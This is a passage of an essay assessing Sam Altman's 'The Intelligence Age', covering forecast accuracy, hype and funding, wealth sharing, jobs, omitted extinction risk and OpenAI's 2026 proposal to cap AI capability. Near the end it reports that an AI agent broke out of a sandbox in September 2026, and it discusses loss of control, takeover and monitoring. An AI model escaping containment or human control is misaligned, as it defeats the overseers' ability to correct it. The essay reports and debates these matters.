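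None of this confirms Altman's date, because the forecasts Todd scored concern things people can count, such as test results and revenue, and superintelligence isn't one of them. He and most other forecasters were also right to expect no large effect on economic output or employment by now. And well-known people in AI do predict too much too soon. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) counted one success among five settled predictions. The four misses include Altman's forecast that AI agents would join the workforce in 2025 and Elon Musk's that AI would be smarter than any human by the end of that year. The site is small and picks the most attention-grabbing predictions, which probably makes the record look worse than it is.

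Todd offers a rule of thumb for company leaders: what they promised in six months tended to arrive in six to 18 months. If the same range applied to Altman's "couple of years" in New Delhi, early versions of superintelligence would arrive between February 2028 and February 2032. The later date is about 2,700 days after the essay. This estimate deserves little confidence, because it applies a rule about short forecasts of definite things to a longer forecast of a vague one. But even if early superintelligence took three times as long as Altman said in New Delhi, the essay's forecast could still be right.

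### The charge of hype

In September 2024 many commentators thought the forecast was advertising. The computer scientist Grady Booch wrote that AI hype "has no basis in reality" and served only to inflate valuations, inflame the public, win headlines and distract from real work in computing. BGR's *'I am so freaking tired of all the AI hype'* (2024) took its title from his post and agreed with him. TechSpot called the essay hyperbolic and suggested that OpenAI's fundraising might have prompted it. Axios' *Altman's hazy AI utopia* noted that the pending investment gave Altman "plenty of incentive" to describe how valuable AI could become.

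David Karpf, who teaches media and public affairs at George Washington University, made the fullest case for the charge of hype in The Atlantic. In *It's Time to Stop Taking Sam Altman at His Word* (2024), he called the essay "textbook Silicon Valley mythmaking". He described the myth as the claim that engineers have basically solved the hard problems, so investors should spend billions now to make trillions later. Karpf had heard the same story about the dot-com boom, nanotechnology, cryptocurrency and robotics. He argued that such stories keep regulators and the public from intervening while investors build empires, and that people should judge AI by its results so far.

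The financial facts are not in dispute. On 2 October 2024, nine days after the essay, OpenAI announced that it had raised $6.6 billion at a valuation of $157 billion. Karpf cites reports that it was burning through $7 billion a year. On 25 September Reuters had reported that OpenAI planned to become a for-profit company outside the nonprofit's control and to give Altman shares. So when he wrote the essay, his company needed a great deal of money, and he may have expected to profit personally if investors believed him. (When the restructuring went through in October 2025, he received no stake.)

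The timing doesn't show that the essay raised OpenAI's valuation. The day after the essay appeared, Axios reported a valuation of roughly $150 billion, and the round was already close to completion. That figure plus the $6.6 billion of new money is almost exactly the final valuation of $157 billion. Investors putting in sums of that size had seen OpenAI's accounts and presumably its plans, so they would have learned little from a short blog post.

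The timing also doesn't show that Altman made up the forecast for the occasion. He had signed a very similar one in May 2023, in a post that argued for international oversight of superintelligence. CBS News' *AI could be smarter than "experts" in 10 years, OpenAI CEO says* pointed out that the post came days after he had warned a Senate committee that AI could "go quite wrong". Karpf comes close to arguing that warnings about a powerful product also advertise it. If so, the motive explains optimistic and alarming statements equally well, and the week of publication would not be evidence either way. OpenAI has needed money in nearly every year of its existence, so most of what Altman says will fall near some funding round.

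Siegler's alternative to the financial explanation is that the essay is a request to governments. He read the closing passage on jobs as an attempt to reassure politicians about their voters. Both explanations could be true, since a company that wins government help with electricity is also a better investment. Both are guesses about what Altman had in mind, but Siegler's also explains why so much of the essay is about infrastructure.

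Even if Altman was promoting his product, his forecast could still be right, because whether superintelligence arrives by 2038 depends on the technology and on how people develop it. Booch claimed that the hype about AI had no basis in reality, and the events of 2026 have gone against that claim. Karpf wrote that for most people the technology seemed to have plateaued, which was fair about chatbots that autumn but badly wrong as a guide to the next two years. His demand that people judge AI by its results is still a good one, but the results now favour Altman far more than they did. Even Platformer's *Sam Altman's second thoughts*, a 2026 piece that accuses OpenAI of fighting democratic oversight, concedes that his predictions "look increasingly prescient".

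Altman gains if people believe superintelligence is near, so his forecast is weaker evidence than the same forecast from someone with nothing at stake. The critics of 2024 mostly gave it no weight at all. Todd's comparison suggests a much smaller discount for company leaders in general, with their short-range promises taking up to three times as long as stated. The essay's phrase already covers anything from 2,000 to 5,000 days, a 2.5-fold range, even without the caveat that "it may take longer".

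## The promise of shared prosperity, and the risks the essay names and omits

Altman predicts that the world will become far richer and that everyone's life can be better than anyone's is now. The second prediction is much harder to fulfil, because total wealth can grow while many people get poorer. The gains would have to reach people who own no part of an AI company, and the only way he offers in the essay to achieve this is cheap compute.

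### How the gains would reach people

Cheap compute spreads benefits by lowering prices. If an AI tutor costs almost nothing to run, a poor family can have one without being given money. On the day the essay appeared, Altman told Axios that intelligence "too cheap to meter" was a nice aspiration, though not a literal statement. Lower prices should work well for spreading anything AI can deliver over a phone. They help less with housing or land, and they don't replace the wages of someone whose work AI now does for less.

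Altman had seen this problem three years earlier. In *Moore's Law for Everything* (2021), he expected AI to shift power from people who live on wages to people who own companies and land. Unless policy changed, he wrote, "most people will end up worse off than they are today". As a remedy, he proposed an American Equity Fund. Each year, large companies would pay the fund 2.5% of their market value in shares, and landowners would pay it 2.5% of their land's value in cash. The fund would distribute the shares and cash to every adult citizen.

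Altman valued American companies at $50 trillion and private land at $30 trillion, and assumed that both would double in ten years. A 2.5% tax on $160 trillion raises $4 trillion, or $16,000 for each of 250 million adults. He reduced this to about $13,500 because the tax itself would lower the value of companies and land. The same tax on OpenAI alone, at its October 2024 valuation, would raise only about $16 per adult. The plan depended on taxing nearly the whole economy, which would be very hard to get through Congress.

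Two months before "The Intelligence Age", Eva Vivalt and colleagues published the results of a trial of cash payments that Altman had helped fund. For three years, 1,000 people on low incomes received $1,000 a month and 2,000 others received $50 a month. Those who received $1,000 worked about 1.3 hours a week less than the others, a modest effect that doesn't settle whether such payments are a good idea. Altman mentioned neither the fund nor the trial in the essay. The essay is closer to an idea he had suggested that May, "universal basic compute", which would give each person a share of a future model's computing capacity to use, sell or give away.

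*Industrial Policy for the Intelligence Age*, which OpenAI published in April 2026, proposed a public wealth fund that would give every citizen a stake in AI-driven growth, a shift of taxation from wages towards capital, and trials of a 32-hour week without loss of pay. The fund and the taxes on capital resemble Altman's 2021 proposals, but OpenAI left open the tax rates and the size of the payments, which he had specified.

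Later that month, Altman (2026), in *Our principles*, wrote that widespread flourishing was "not guaranteed" and that a small group might gain power. He also asked governments for new economic models to spread the benefits of AI, according to eWeek's *Sam Altman Wrote OpenAI’s Principles. The Timing Is Hard to Ignore*. Developments Today's *OpenAI frames AGI as a political and economic question* says that one of the principles, universal prosperity, involves giving everybody easy-to-use AI with substantial compute. So Altman kept the mechanism from 2024 but no longer treated it as enough. OpenAI's own contribution is mainly the stake of roughly 26% that its nonprofit parent has held since the restructuring, which supports charitable work but pays citizens no dividend.

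### What intelligence and energy can't supply

In a passage that Siegler quotes, Altman describes nearly limitless intelligence as the ability to generate great ideas, and abundant energy as "the ability to make them happen". Many good ideas fail for other reasons, such as a lack of money or permission, or opposition from people who stand to lose.

Steven Levy, in WIRED, doubted the promise because better technology doesn't automatically improve human behaviour. The world already grows enough food for everyone, yet more than 600 million people still go hungry. The best reply is that technology can do a great deal of good even in the hands of flawed people. Around 1800, roughly four in ten children died before the age of five. Today about one in 27 does, although people are presumably no kinder. But an improved average doesn't show that everyone will benefit, as Altman promised.

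James Temple made a more specific objection to Altman's climate promise in *Sorry, AI won't "fix" climate change* (MIT Technology Review, 2024). He argued that much of the technology for cutting emissions already exists. The slow part is replacing power plants, factories and vehicles around the world while politics and economic interests protect the old ones. If an AI system invented a better battery, people would still have to build the factory and the power lines.

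Invention can still change the politics by making clean energy cheaper. Solar panels became about 90% cheaper in the 2010s, and countries with little interest in climate policy now install them to save money. Altman also wrote that fixing the climate would happen incrementally. In the meantime, AI adds to the demand for power. The International Energy Agency estimated in *Energy and AI* (2025) that data centres used about 1.5% of the world's electricity in 2024 and that their consumption would more than double by 2030. Cheaper clean energy could outweigh this added demand. Temple still seems right that "fixing" is the wrong word for what better ideas can do by themselves.

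Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan extend the point to the whole economy in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (2026). They call AI transformative and expect it to keep improving quickly, but they think human and organisational change will set the pace of its effects. Narayanan had given software as an example in September. A year earlier, many people had expected software output to explode once AI wrote nearly all the code. Many companies have since roughly reached that point and ship software moderately faster, but he finds it unclear whether users are any better off. He thinks this is because people can hand AI anything they understand well enough to specify as a task, but still do the work between those tasks, which is essential and hard to formalise.

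Perhaps AI will soon do the work in between as well. Narayanan grants that models might soon overcome their current weaknesses in creativity and judgment, and that what happens in software may not happen in other fields. The 2026 proofs also show that AI can advance a field quickly when nobody has to give permission. But most of what Altman promises, from healthcare to the climate, requires permission, so the argument that institutions will slow AI's effects is much stronger there.

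### Jobs

Slow institutions make Altman's forecast that "most jobs will change more slowly than most people think" more plausible. But much of the friction that protects jobs also delays the prosperity he promises, so he can't easily predict both quick benefits and slow disruption.

The forecast is vague because Altman doesn't say what most people think. One rough guide is a Pew Research Center survey from April 2025, in which 64% of American adults expected AI to lead to fewer jobs over the next 20 years. *Labor market impacts of AI* (2026), by Maxim Massenkoff and Peter McCrory of Anthropic, found no systematic rise in unemployment since late 2022 among the workers whose jobs are most exposed to AI. Anthropic has an interest in how people see AI, but this result goes against a warning by its chief executive, Dario Amodei, that AI could eliminate half of entry-level office jobs within five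 years.

Young workers may be an exception. Massenkoff and McCrory saw tentative signs that employers had slowed their hiring of young people in exposed occupations. Erik Brynjolfsson and colleagues had used payroll records in *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (2025) to show that employment among 22- to 25-year-olds in the most exposed occupations had fallen 13% relative to less exposed ones, while older workers in those occupations kept their jobs. The technology industry was also recovering from a hiring boom in those years, so AI may not be the whole cause.

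Altman's sentence has therefore held up for two years, and Todd's finding in October 2026 that AI had not yet had a large effect on employment supports it. It would be rash to assume that it will hold for much longer, because the models of late 2026 are far more capable than those in use when the payroll and unemployment data were collected, and companies take time to reorganise.

Altman has sounded less reassuring since the essay. In "The Gentle Singularity" he expected "whole classes of jobs going away", though he thought a much richer world could consider new policies. In July 2025 he told a Federal Reserve conference that AI would wipe out some categories of work, such as customer support. In New Delhi in February 2026 he accused some companies of blaming AI for layoffs they would have made anyway, but said some of the displacement was real. All of this is compatible with the essay's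 claim of slow change in "most jobs", which is hard to disprove partly because it allows for such losses.

Siegler agreed with Altman about the long run because people have adapted to every earlier technology. The lamplighter example is weaker evidence for this than it seems, because electric light couldn't do the next job the lamplighter found, while a superintelligence, on most definitions, could. Altman answers that people want to create and to be useful to one another, which is plausible, but that doesn't mean anyone will pay them for it. If AI pushes wages down across the economy, most people's living standards will depend on ownership and taxes, which Altman covered in 2021 but left out in 2024.

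### The risks Altman left out

Altman names two specific dangers in the essay. AI could disrupt the labour market, and a shortage of it could lead to wars and favour the rich. He also mentions "very complex and extremely high-stakes challenges" without saying what they are. He never mentions that people might lose control of AI or that it might kill them.

In February 2015, months before he co-founded OpenAI, Altman wrote on his blog that superhuman machine intelligence was "probably the greatest threat to the continued existence of humanity". He explained that a machine indifferent to people, even if not hostile, might wipe them out while pursuing some other goal, since most goals could use resources that people are using.

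In May 2023 Altman signed a one-sentence statement from the Center for AI Safety that called for the world to take the risk of human extinction from AI as seriously as pandemics and nuclear war. Bensinger, tanagrabeast and colleagues (2025) note in *The Problem*, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's introduction to the danger, that the three most cited living AI scientists signed it too. One of them, Geoffrey Hinton, has called a 10% chance of extinction within 20 years reasonable, and has also said he personally thinks the risk is above 50%. Bensinger and colleagues expect extinction if anyone builds superintelligence with methods like today's. Even the lowest of these estimates is far too high for an account of AI's downsides to leave out extinction.

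Critics noticed the change at once. Andrea Miotti, who runs the campaign group ControlAI, set the 2015 sentence beside the 2024 sentence about labour markets. Axios wrote that Altman didn't "even bother to counter" experts' fears that a superintelligent AI could turn against its creators. Zvi Mowshowitz argued that Altman assumes throughout that AI is a mere tool whose new abilities will serve whatever people want. The essay's wording supports him, since Altman writes about putting AI into people's hands and amplifying human abilities, and treats even models that help build their successors purely as a benefit.

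The essay's length and subject partly excuse the omission, since a thousand words on the benefits of AI can't cover every risk, and Altman had written about this one elsewhere. But he could have told readers in a sentence that he was leaving it out and why. Amodei also set the risks aside in *Machines of Loving Grace*, a far longer essay on benefits published less than three weeks later, but he said so at the start and explained his reasons. Altman also chose to discuss downsides, and used jobs as his example instead of this risk.

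The essay's argument has a gap that its short length doesn't excuse. Superintelligence brings prosperity only if it does what people want, so a reader can accept everything Altman writes about deep learning, compute and energy and still expect a disaster if developers fail at alignment. Altman's only answer is to promise that "we will solve the remaining problems", without giving a reason to believe it.

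The essay's silence about extinction mattered more because of its timing. In May 2024, OpenAI had disbanded its team for controlling superintelligent AI. That September, California's governor was deciding whether to sign SB 1047, a bill on catastrophic AI risks that OpenAI opposed. He vetoed it six days after the essay appeared. There is no sign that the essay influenced him, but a politician who relied on it would not have learned that Altman had ever worried about AI causing human extinction.

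### The call for limits in November 2026

On 30 November 2026, Altman wrote about loss of control again, in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, published with Greg Brockman. They still called it imperative to build smarter AI. But according to Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, they would "rather never build superintelligence" than surrender humanity's control over its own future. In the 2024 essay, Altman was confident of reaching superintelligence and attached no such condition.

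This was partly a return to an older position. In their May 2023 post, Altman, Brockman and Sutskever had suggested that developers might agree to limit how fast the most advanced AI improves each year, and that an international authority should inspect the largest projects. The idea of a cap had also been spreading that autumn. Newton (2026), in *Does intelligence need a hard cap?*, reported that people debated it at The Curve, a Berkeley conference for AI executives, nonprofit leaders and officials. OpenAI also had its own reasons for concern. In September an AI agent had broken out of a sandbox, a closed environment meant to contain it, and the company had responded by temporarily halting the training and testing of its strongest models.

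Altman and Brockman's first principle is to limit how smart superintelligence becomes relative to people. *Today's AI safety posts* (Reece, 2026) quotes their argument that people may be unable to control even a perfectly aligned AI if it is vastly beyond their understanding. This principle abandons the assumption, which Mowshowitz had criticised, that superintelligence would be a mere tool, since nobody would need to cap a tool's intelligence. The limits could rise as safety techniques become more reliable and people become more capable.

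Their second principle would require developers to show they have sufficient safeguards before passing each capability threshold. The first threshold should depend on whether people can still monitor what the models do. Altman and Brockman suggest perplexity as a shared measure of progress, which OpenAI calls its "closest approximation of model IQ". Perplexity is the exponential of the loss, so it has the same weakness as loss. A limit on perplexity alone would have treated GPT-4o and the far more capable o3 alike.

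Constantin points out that Altman and Brockman don't say where the first limit should be, who would check that companies obey it, or what would happen to a company that broke it. The phrase "relative to people" is also ambiguous. If people count as more capable when they have AI to help them, each better model could raise the limit for the next.

Many readers were unimpressed. The Canadian education writer Stephen Downes thought the proposal amounted to saying that "there are no limits" (Downes, 2026). His commentary, *People must remain in control of the future*, has the same title as the OpenAI post it discusses. His description goes slightly too far, because a limit that can rise still applies until it does. But the limit has no number, so a company can't break it, and for now his description is accurate in practice.

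Landymore (2026), in *Sam Altman Says He's Deeply Concerned AI Is Progressing Too Fast*, compared the news to a satirical headline and wished for someone who could do something about it. OpenAI answers that a cautious company will fall behind unless its rivals follow the same rules, and says its September pause came "at a real competitive cost". Still, Anthropic acted alone that same day. Amodei announced that the company had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks and would wait 14 days before using any new frontier model for research on improving later ones. Both delays are short, but he gave figures for both. Reece sees Amodei as more concerned about how fast AI advances, and OpenAI as more concerned about how far it gets ahead of people.

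Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI #197*, was more sympathetic. He called OpenAI's post excellent and shared its opposition to handing the future over to AI. But he expects strong pressure towards a handover once somebody builds a superintelligence, and he thinks the known alternatives look worse. Declaring that handover isn't the plan, he wrote, "is not a plan". The next day, in *Being Against Handoverism*, Mowshowitz (2026) discussed a suggestion from the OpenAI researcher Boaz Barak, who would use monitoring and control to keep people in charge and help aligned AIs stay ahead of misaligned ones. Even that would require a cap on the rate of progress, and according to Mowshowitz, Barak doesn't know a good way to set one. The only alternative Mowshowitz considers less bad than a handover is not building superintelligence at all.
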